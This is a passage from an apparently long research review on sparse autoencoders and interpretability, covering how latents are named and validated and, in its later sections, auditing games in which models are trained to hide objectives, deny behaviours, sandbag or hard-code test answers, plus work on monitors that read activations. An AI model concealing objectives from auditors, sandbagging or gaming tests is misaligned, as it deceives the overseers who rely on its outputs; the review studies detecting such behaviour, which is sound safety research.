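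3. They give a scoring model the description and a mixture of passages, some that activate the latent and some that don't. The scoring model picks out the ones that should activate it, and its success rate is the name's score.

For example, one latent was active on passages with phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The naming model described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

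Other versions differ mainly in the naming model's input. Jiang and colleagues give it ten activating and ten non-activating texts, and tell it to also look at the words before the marked tokens. These words matter because the subject model processes text from left to right, so its activation on a token depends on that token and everything before it.

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of naming a million latents at $200, not including training the SAE. Generating the stories for a million concept pairs would cost about $480,000 at the price in *From Stories to Features*.

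The scoring step can test whole passages or individual tokens, and the two tests catch different errors. Suppose a latent is active on the word "the", but only in legal documents. The name "the word 'the'" would correctly identify the active tokens, but it would fail the test on whole passages because nearly every passage where the latent is inactive also contains "the".

### How names go wrong

A name depends on which passages the naming model reads. Paulo and colleagues found that the most strongly activating passages often produce names that are too narrow, while passages from across the whole range of activation strengths can produce names that are too broad. Because of the 32-token limit, a latent that tracks something over several paragraphs may also appear to have no pattern.

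Rare latents are even harder to name. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma-2-9B, about 30 per cent of the latents in each layer were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15 per cent were never active. Using longer passages reduced the share that were never active to 5 per cent. This is a particular problem for discovery because a rare latent may represent a concept that nobody would think to list.

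Some latents are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. One of Gemma's latents makes the model write words related to reputation, but its activating texts share no simple property. Its name scored only 0.6 when the scoring model had to recognise those texts. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a score based on steering, which measures whether text written under the latent's influence makes its name easier to predict.

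A name can also score highly because the test is easy. Suppose a latent is active only on case citations, and the naming model calls it "legal text". That name is too broad, because most legal passages contain no citations. But if only 1 per cent of random passages are legal, a test with 50 activating passages and 50 random passages on which the latent is inactive would produce half an error on average, and the name would score 99.5 per cent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the inactive passages are ones that activate a similar latent. It also has two language models score each other's names instead of their own.

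The scoring model makes mistakes too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe latents, then had a judge compare each description with the latent's automatic name. Of the descriptions the paper examined that the judge had scored zero, only about 27 per cent were clear errors by the trained model. In 43.5 per cent of cases the automatic name was poor, in 11 per cent the judge was wrong, and in 18 per cent the latent was active too rarely to describe well. These figures cover only cases of complete disagreement, so they do not show how often automatic names are poor overall.

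A low score does not show whether the name or the latent is at fault. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that helps people tell them apart. Three language models name each latent and three metrics score the names, on the assumption that a name is more reliable when they agree. Human experts then sort the failures:

| Failure | Source | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | SAE | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily, such as mathematical terms |
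| Noisy activation | SAE | The activating texts have no common pattern |
| Missed syntax | Naming model | The name omits a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending |
| Missed context | Naming model | The name omits a shared topic, domain or tone |

A better naming model can fix the last two problems but not the first two. Incoherent splitting is especially hard to notice because each latent looks sensible on its own. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between language models may reflect shared biases. Their tool therefore has people judge a small sample of latents, and a classifier extends those judgements to all 16,384.

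The naming model can also leave a latent unnamed. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) requires this when the evidence is too noisy or contradictory, since "forced labels are worse than honest abstention". Without that option, the model must name even a latent whose texts have nothing in common.

### Latents without names

The effect of a limited vocabulary is easiest to see when the vocabulary is a fixed list. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on activations from CLIP, a model that places images and their captions in the same space. They named each latent after one of the 20,000 most frequent English words:

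$$\text{name}(c) = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\bigl(\mathbf{p}_c, T(v)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_c$ is the latent's decoder vector and $T(v)$ is CLIP's vector for the word $v$. A simple classifier then sorted images using the named latents. The list of concepts used to build a concept bottleneck model may include some that the underlying network cannot detect. Rao and colleagues instead found concepts in the network first and named them afterward, so every concept came from the network.

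Many of the names fitted well. The latent named "asleep" was active on sleeping animals of various species, in datasets the SAE was not trained on. But the formula always returns a word, even when none of the 20,000 is close. In a user study, people found the images for a latent less consistent when its best word was a poor match. Some of the poorly matched latents may represent no clear concept, while others may represent a concept whose word or phrase is not on the list. Rao and colleagues expect a larger vocabulary to improve the names.

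If a language model never proposes a concept, nobody writes stories for it, so it has no detector. An SAE latent, by contrast, exists before anyone names it, so a researcher can rank latents by how well they predict clicks or how much they change during fine-tuning. HypotheSAEs and OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment both selected latents this way and named them afterwards. A researcher who has narrowed thousands of latents down to ten can read the examples herself, show them to an expert or try a better naming model. AxBench suggests that this is worth doing, because its SAE detected concepts far better when latents were selected using labelled data than when they were selected by their automatic names.

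That advantage disappears if the researcher selects latents by name. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two models, they looked for latents whose names sounded potentially concerning. They would have missed a dangerous latent with a harmless name. The naming model's vocabulary then limits what a researcher can find with an SAE, much as it limits a generated list.

Even with good selection, the researcher needs reason to believe that the latent reflects the subject model rather than an accident of SAE training.

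### Different runs, different dictionaries

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called a seed. If SAEs recovered a model's own set of concepts, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the similarity within pairs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

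For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared with another SAE. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, 42 per cent were shared. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each one appeared in none of the others. Overlap increased with longer training but fell as the number of latents grew.

Many of the unshared latents had good names. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a score of 0.865. Its nearest partner in another SAE represented something unrelated, so a researcher who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the concept. This directly supports Potts's complaint that training may fail to find a concept.

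Researchers who rely on Gemma Scope may not notice that an SAE's latents depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose report that DeepMind told them every SAE in that collection started from the same seed. Similar latents in two of its SAEs are therefore not independent confirmation of a concept.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated the chance that each latent would reappear in another run. The average was about 75 per cent, but most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable latents damaged the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents also tended to represent less interesting things. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions,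 compared with 11 per cent for the stable latents.

Although few of the unstable latents reappeared individually, together they covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Two SAEs can divide the same region into different latents, just as two maps can cover the same town with grids at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations about as well.

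Even so, a good name does not show that a latent will reappear in another SAE. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of latents had a close match when the SAE was trained on 5 million tokens, compared with 29 per cent at 50 million. Interpretability scores did not rise similarly with more data, and the SAEs trained on less data often scored higher.

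How much instability matters depends on the claim. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, and new headlines confirm this, the finding holds even if no other SAE contains that latent. Instability only means that another run might have missed it. A claim that the subject model represents a concept needs more evidence, such as an intervention on the model or a latent that reappears across runs.

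### Is there a true set of concepts?

SAEs might disagree because training is imperfect or because there is no single correct answer. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that requiring few active entries narrows the choice and can make the answer unique under certain assumptions. But with limited data and imperfect training, several sparse solutions may fit equally well, and some may capture only noise. Liu, Gao and colleagues also point out that the theory behind SAEs does not specify how a latent should relate to a human concept, so researchers have no agreed test of whether a latent has captured one.

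Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds every activation from a few items in a large fixed set of "atomic" features. Under certain conditions, they prove that this set is the only efficient one. They also prove that even an SAE too small to contain all the features should recover the most common ones. If feature $i$ is active on a proportion $p_i$ of texts and the SAE has $m$ latents, the guarantee covers every feature for which

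$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The sum runs over the features too rare to be among the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. The SAE recovers a feature if it is common enough compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary, taken together. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary 16 times larger would guarantee only four times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guaranteed number.

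They tested the theory on two embedding models. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, about 70 per cent had a match in every larger SAE, up to one with 131,072. SAEs trained on different texts shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents. With principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, the overlap was at most 15 per cent and usually almost none. Some latents that mixed several meanings split into separate latents in larger SAEs. For example, one latent in the small SAE was active on both mathematical transforms and the *Transformers* films, which had separate latents in the large SAE.

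The 70 per cent figure is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent, because small dictionaries contain mostly common concepts, a larger dictionary offers more possible matches, and the newer test compared only decoder vectors. All three authors also co-wrote the position paper defending SAEs for discovery. The embedding models they tested are reader models, so the result provides little evidence about the internals of chatbots.

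If the theory is right, it still leaves a problem for discovery. An SAE is more likely to miss rare concepts than common ones, or to learn them differently in each run, and a language model is also more likely to leave rare concepts off a list.

### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same bias towards common concepts in a simulation where they knew the true features. They invented 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and mixed about 20 at a time into artificial activations with 100 dimensions. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

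The true features of a real model are unknown, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn less. In one version the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder did. In a third, *soft-frozen* version, the decoder vectors could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting given concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

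The soft-frozen version is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by 37 degrees, so a vector that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The encoder can also learn freely. The fully frozen versions accounted for only about 60 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary SAE and 79 per cent for a soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Training therefore contributes something, but the usual scores barely distinguish a freely trained dictionary from one that had to stay near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

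In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A random network still computes different activations for different words, so an SAE can find latents for single words, which a naming model can easily describe. A set of well-named latents may therefore reflect only the text and nothing the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAEs with random baselines and measuring how abstract their latents are.

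These results are more damaging to claims about a subject model than to studies of headlines or reviews. Neither a plausible name nor a high score shows that the model uses the concept. In studies of headlines or reviews, researchers are interested in the text itself and test each concept on new examples.

### Concepts with no ready name

Reading a system's internals would be most useful when the system has learned something people have not. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its activations for concepts that human players lacked. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and found directions in activation space that separated the two. They kept directions that helped another network learn to choose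 AlphaZero's moves and that seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

The study then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated them, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new positions. All four improved. With so few players, practice or luck could explain some of the improvement, but the study shows how people can use an unnamed concept by learning it from examples.

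A language model trained on human chess writing would have had difficulty proposing these concepts, since the researchers had filtered out what human games already contained. The study is not a success for SAEs, though, because it did not use one. It also relied on a form of supervision, the contrast between preferred and rejected moves, with labels that came from AlphaZero's search instead of from a person or a language model.

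*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applies SAEs to this kind of comparison, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero. Its examples include a latent that seems to track the safety of pieces and another that seems to track threats by rooks. Any list of chess concepts would include both, and Poupart chose the examples by hand. A probe on the latents barely distinguished good lines from worse ones, with an F1 of at most 0.58. Poupart concludes that human experts may have to stay involved in the interpretation, because a language model that names the latents would be another black box.

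Biological models, which Peng and colleagues mention in their position paper as another use for SAEs, provide a different kind of test. These models learn from sequences of amino acids or DNA instead of text, so their latents do not come with accompanying words.

In *InterPLM* (2025), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and compared the latents with expert annotations in the Swiss-Prot database. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched known concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, compared with up to 46 neurons per layer. The matches are good evidence that SAEs recover real biology, but not that SAEs are needed to discover it. The 143 concepts the latents matched were already in the database, so a language model could have listed them and a researcher could have trained probes on the annotations.

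Other latents had coherent patterns that matched no annotation. Simon and Zou had a language model describe some of these using database entries for the proteins that activated them, so the descriptions still relied on existing biological vocabulary. Some latents also pointed to annotations missing from the database. Finding a missing label for a familiar motif is useful, but it doesn't add a new concept.

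In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) also studied ESM-2, training linear probes on SAE latents to predict protein properties such as heat stability and location in the cell. Some of the most predictive latents matched sequence patterns that biologists already knew to matter. Others had no known function, and the researchers suggest that these may reflect unknown mechanisms. A language model would have had little basis for proposing them, but laboratory experiments would be needed to establish a mechanism, since the probes show only that a latent is linked with a property.

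A latent for a familiar concept can still lead to a useful finding, as it did in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Brixi and colleagues (2025) found SAE latents for the boundaries of protein-coding regions, for elements of protein structure and for prophages, which are viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. They checked these against existing genome annotations, and the latents for coding regions also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome. The prophage latent was also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Biologists already knew that spacers come from viruses, so a language model could have suggested the connection, but it would not have shown that Evo 2 represents the two together.

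## Finding behaviours that were deliberately hidden

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a behaviour into a model, usually along with a habit of denying it, and investigators who have not been told what the behaviour is try to identify it. This tests whether the investigators can propose the right concept themselves, which a comparison that starts from named concepts cannot test. The researchers who trained the model know the behaviour, so they can score the investigators' answer, whereas a comparison of ordinary models has no known answer to score against.

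Many later games follow the one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The model in that game had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings and score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and his team had also trained it to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting active latents.

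Semantic search, a simpler method than unsupervised discovery with an SAE, finds texts by meaning instead of exact wording. In his exchange with Nanda, Marks wrote that it had proved a good baseline in the game. He thought a result like this could suggest that the SAE's task was less impressive than it had seemed, and that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than people had believed. He leaned almost entirely towards the second conclusion, because the search results showed how much people can learn about training data without interpretability.

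Semantic search helps only investigators who have the training data. Outside auditors generally get only black-box access to a model before its release, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Semantic search would probably also find less if a model had learned its objective from rewards alone, since there might be no text that describes the objective.

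### An automated auditing game

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, which can investigate many models many times. They built 56 models for it to investigate, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, need a particular setting.

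Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other two learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Within each pair, one model had weaker training against disclosure, which used only examples of responses that kept the secret. The other had stronger training, which also penalised responses that revealed it.

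The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if at least one was right. The investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, an auxiliary model wrote many varied text openings, the PRISM-4 model continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. Two other elicitation techniques that also used an auxiliary model to write the inputs reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, none of the three techniques did better than chat.

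The white-box tools did worse than these three. SAEs helped little on any type of model. The same was true of the *logit lens*, which converts an activation from a middle layer into the tokens the model would predict from it. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

SAEs did make a large difference for one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the SAE, it received latent names related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. But *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to 14 successes, and two of the black-box tools led to 15.

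### How the behaviour was trained in

The best tool came first because of its results on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs with the weaker training against disclosure and 82.6 per cent with the stronger. Since its overall average was 58.0 per cent, its average on the transcript-trained models must have been about 31 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues note that continuing raw text resembles how the document-trained models learned their behaviour. The tool may therefore work partly by getting a model to reproduce text like its training documents, which would make it similar to searching the training data.

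The white-box tools also did best on document-trained models. With the weaker training against disclosure, the agent's success rate on these models averaged 46.9 per cent across the five tools, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On the matching transcript-trained models, the tools made almost no difference, and the success rate was around 34 per cent with or without them. On models with the stronger training, the tools slightly lowered the success rate, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained models.

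The hardest models had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training against disclosure. The agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. The average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. If real hidden behaviours resemble these, the benchmark results don't favour either black-box or white-box methods.

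### Evidence the agent failed to use

A tool can produce good evidence that an investigator fails to use. To measure this, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each tool's output to a language model that knew the hidden behaviour and asked it whether the output pointed towards that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the investigating agent. The researchers call this difference the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations for it.

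First, agents underuse tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text but had to write the openings itself, it never used this tool. Second, a tool can distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those.

Summaries of transcripts had mixed effects for a similar reason. One tool gave agents summaries of 50 conversations that an automated auditor called Petri had held with the model. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In 41 of 64 runs, they discovered that a model deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. But they discovered a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so the summaries covered only some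 of the situations in which a behaviour could appear. Overall, agents did slightly worse with the summaries, at 30.9 per cent.

The third explanation is that judging a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it wrote code that only returned the expected answers to the given tests. The SAE produced a latent named for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked for hard-coded answers.

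The gap makes the poor SAE results harder to interpret. The SAE was trained on the original Llama, so it may have had no latent for a newly trained behaviour. The tool ranked latents by how active they were on 50 general questions, filtered out incoherent groups and gave the agent the names of the rest. Unlike OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, it did not compare the latents' activity with their activity in the original model. AuditBench is good evidence that the names of the most active latents give an agent little help, but it did not test selecting latents by how much their activity had changed.

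This does not fully explain the SAEs' poor performance. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned the SAE tool on 12 models before the main experiment, and the black-box techniques also had a gap until an auxiliary model took over the writing. Perhaps white-box tools need similar help or a more capable agent, but neither would supply evidence that is missing from the activations.

### The model that assumes the user is a woman

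Cywiński and colleagues ran a narrower game with three kinds of secret. One kind of model gave hints about a hidden word without ever stating it. Another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but would not reveal what the instruction was. A third assumed the user was a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

The female version of the third is very probably the model on which output summaries failed. Both studies describe a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to assume that the user is a woman, and three researchers, Cywiński, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, worked on both. Kempf and colleagues suspected that access to the model's internals would have revealed the assumption, and Cywiński and colleagues' results partly support this.

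They asked everyday questions such as "How can I improve my posture while I work at a desk?", for which the user's gender rarely matters. A small language model acted as the auditor and guessed the gender from a single exchange. From the text alone, it was right 51.8 per cent of the time, which is about chance. With the names of the active SAE latents as well, it was right 85.4 per cent of the time. With names from the original Gemma, which had not learned the secret, it was right 50.0 per cent of the time. (All these figures are averages over two models, one that assumes the user is a woman and one that assumes the user is a man.) The activations therefore contained information about the assumed gender even on prompts where the answers revealed almost nothing about it.

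However, the auditor had a large advantage over Kempf and colleagues' summariser. It was told that the model had been trained to know the user's gender and only had to choose between male and female, so gender was an input to the task rather than an output, in Peng and colleagues' terms. An investigator without that hint would have had to notice a few gender-related names among as many as 200 and realise that they mattered. Even with the hint, Cywiński and colleagues split the auditor's work into stages because they expected so many names to overwhelm it. The study did not test an auditor that was told only that the model was hiding something, so although it shows that the secret was readable, it does not show that anyone would have discovered it.

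They also tested prompts that asked for the secret directly, and here they included black-box elicitation techniques. The auditor always knew what kind of secret it was looking for:

| Secret | Text alone | Best SAE method | Best other white-box method | Best black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Encoded instruction | 13.4 | 42.5 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| User's gender | 50.5 | 87.0 | 66.2 | 97.7 |

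The scores are percentages of correct guesses, except for the encoded instruction, where the score measures how close the best of five guesses came to the instruction's meaning. Black-box techniques scored highest in all three settings, although no method did well on the hidden word.

The hidden-word case also shows a limit on reading activations. White-box methods raised the auditor's accuracy from 42.1 to as much as 85.1 per cent when the model was giving hints, but hardly helped when it was refusing a direct request. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret, so the secret is represented in its activations only some of the time. An investigator who reads activations, like one who reads text, therefore still has to find a prompt that makes the model use the secret. The prompt does not have to make the model reveal it, though, and for the assumed gender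 even a question about posture was enough.

### Traces left by narrow training

Some white-box successes may come from how researchers build these models. They usually take a finished chatbot and train it further on data about a single subject (narrow fine-tuning). Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the subject.

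They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

This method resembles computing a difference-in-means vector, except that it compares two models on the same texts instead of one model on two kinds of text. It requires no labels, list of concepts or SAE. The researchers converted each vector into related tokens and also used it for steering. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its vector produced tokens such as "Culinary", and when the researchers steered the model with it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began with a cake-baking method.

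They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for a black-box agent with 50 questions. The first agent gave a detailed description that earned at least 4 points out of 5 in 30 per cent of cases, and the black-box agent did so in 1 per cent. Without asking any questions, the first agent still identified the general subject in 82 per cent of cases.

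Minder and colleagues concluded that the traces are a form of overfitting, which weakens the case these results make for unsupervised methods that read activations. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict them slightly better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j$ with the original model's. All three models they tried then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text, as expected if the traces are overfitting.

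Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten on the subject weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts the agent's average score was no higher than 2 out of 5. In some models the extra text also interfered with learning the false facts. The broad fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. The 91 per cent figure is therefore little evidence about behaviours that arise in a developer's ordinary training.

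The same effect influenced Cywiński and colleagues' results. In an earlier draft, they trained the hidden-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and white-box methods looked unrealistically good at finding the hidden word. In the later version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data. The effect may also help explain why white-box methods helped on AuditBench's document-trained models, since its transcript-trained models were trained on equal amounts of demonstrations and general conversation.

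### Changing the recipe

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each behaviour into models with about a billion parameters, using seven methods, and adjusted the training until all versions showed the behaviour at similar rates. In most cases, a language model learned almost nothing about the behaviours from the models' answers to unrelated prompts, so any success in identifying them would have to come from the activations.

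White-box methods still worked much better on some versions than on others. One of the seven training methods, meant to be more realistic, worked the behaviour into data from the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. Models trained this way were often among the hardest to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues also made second-generation models, which learned the behaviour only from the outputs of the first. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time in the first generation and 16.3 per cent in the second. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

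In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made no real difference in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had reported a reliable effect. The ranking of training methods also changed with the behaviour, the interpretability technique and the base model. A good result on one set of planted behaviours may therefore not carry over to the same behaviours planted in another way.

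Fine-tuning can make white-box methods look too good by leaving a trace, but it can also make them look too bad by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that crude fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The correlation does not establish that the damage made the logit lens work less well.

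Wang, Bau and Wallace also built models with biases in medical reasoning, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. An agent audited 163 of these models, starting with ten biased answers from each. For the racial bias, the agent did better with any of the three white-box tools, including an SAE, than with black-box access alone. For the age bias, steering towards honesty, which was one of the three tools, lowered its score by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Black-box success depended heavily on whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a rank correlation of 0.79), since a reader can find a bias that is stated in the text.

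They advise against mixing in general conversations as a routine precaution. In every comparison they ran, the mixing made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat dataset, the share of reasoning in bulleted lists rose from 1.5 to 11.1 per cent. The mixing is meant to remove readable traces from the activations, but their models had almost none to begin with.

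### What a black-box win shows

When a black-box method wins an auditing game, it shows that someone could elicit that planted behaviour. The objection depends on the much broader claim that black-box methods can elicit any behaviour worth finding, and planted behaviours are a poor sample for testing that claim.

Deliberately hidden behaviours are a poor sample because of how researchers make them. In AuditBench, each behaviour began as a description of about a sentence, which language models used to write the transcripts and documents. The researchers then confirmed that each model showed its behaviour in scenarios designed to bring it out. Every behaviour in the benchmark is therefore one that a language model can describe and that the right prompts are known to produce. A behaviour without a convenient name, or with a trigger that nobody would think of, could not have entered the benchmark.

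The results are also more mixed for harder targets. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A sandbagging model's answers look like genuine failures, so its transcripts may contain little to find. But white-box methods did slightly worse than chat on AuditBench's hardest models, and several of their best results elsewhere came from models with unusually readable traces or from auditors who knew what kind of secret to look for.

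AuditBench also led to one unplanned discovery. A language model read 11,060 of the agent's transcripts, looking for faults other than the planted ones, and found that some models kept writing after the end of their answer and invented the user's next message. The researchers traced this to a bug in their training data, fixed it and retrained the models. Reading outputs is best at finding unknown behaviours like this one, which appeared in about a fifth of the sampled transcripts and was easy to see once someone looked.

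## What activations reveal that a transcript does not

A method that reads outputs can find only what the outputs contain. Activations can reveal more, but a model computes them only from its input and its weights. Anyone with the transcript already has the input, so activations can add information only about the weights and what the weights compute from that input. They might show that the model has learned a secret, or that it represents a question as a test. They cannot reveal a fact about the user that neither the transcript nor the training data reveals.

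### What a monitor can settle

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, states this argument formally. Let $\pi$ stand for one run of the subject model, including its weights, its input and the whole computation, and let $A(\pi)$ be the set of statements that are true of that run. A monitor reads only some part of the run, $X(\pi)$, which might be the transcript, an activation or both. If it reads $x$, the statements it can settle are

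$$A_X(x) = \bigcap\,\{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

A monitor can establish that a statement about a run is true if the statement holds for every run that would have given the monitor the same reading. Suppose two models have each learned to hide a word, and both give the hint "it moves in the wind". One is hiding "leaf" and the other "flag". The transcripts are identical, so nobody can tell the models apart by reading them, but their activations may differ.

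A monitor that reads both an activation and the transcript can outperform a transcript reader only on statements whose truth the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï's main example is secrets that a model learned in fine-tuning. A monitor that reads only the activation may do worse than a transcript reader, because an activation doesn't necessarily preserve every detail of the input.

This comparison is with a single transcript, but a black-box investigator can prompt the model again, and every new answer carries information about the weights. After a dozen hints, the investigator could easily tell "leaf" from "flag". The advantage of activations over black-box methods in general is therefore narrower. It covers only facts about the weights that no practical set of prompts would bring out.

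In another respect, the argument is too strict because it assumes a reader who draws every conclusion the text supports. An essay may contain enough clues to identify the writer's native language, but a reader may miss them. If the subject model has already inferred the language, that reader could get the answer from its activations instead of working it out from the text.

### Turning an activation into words

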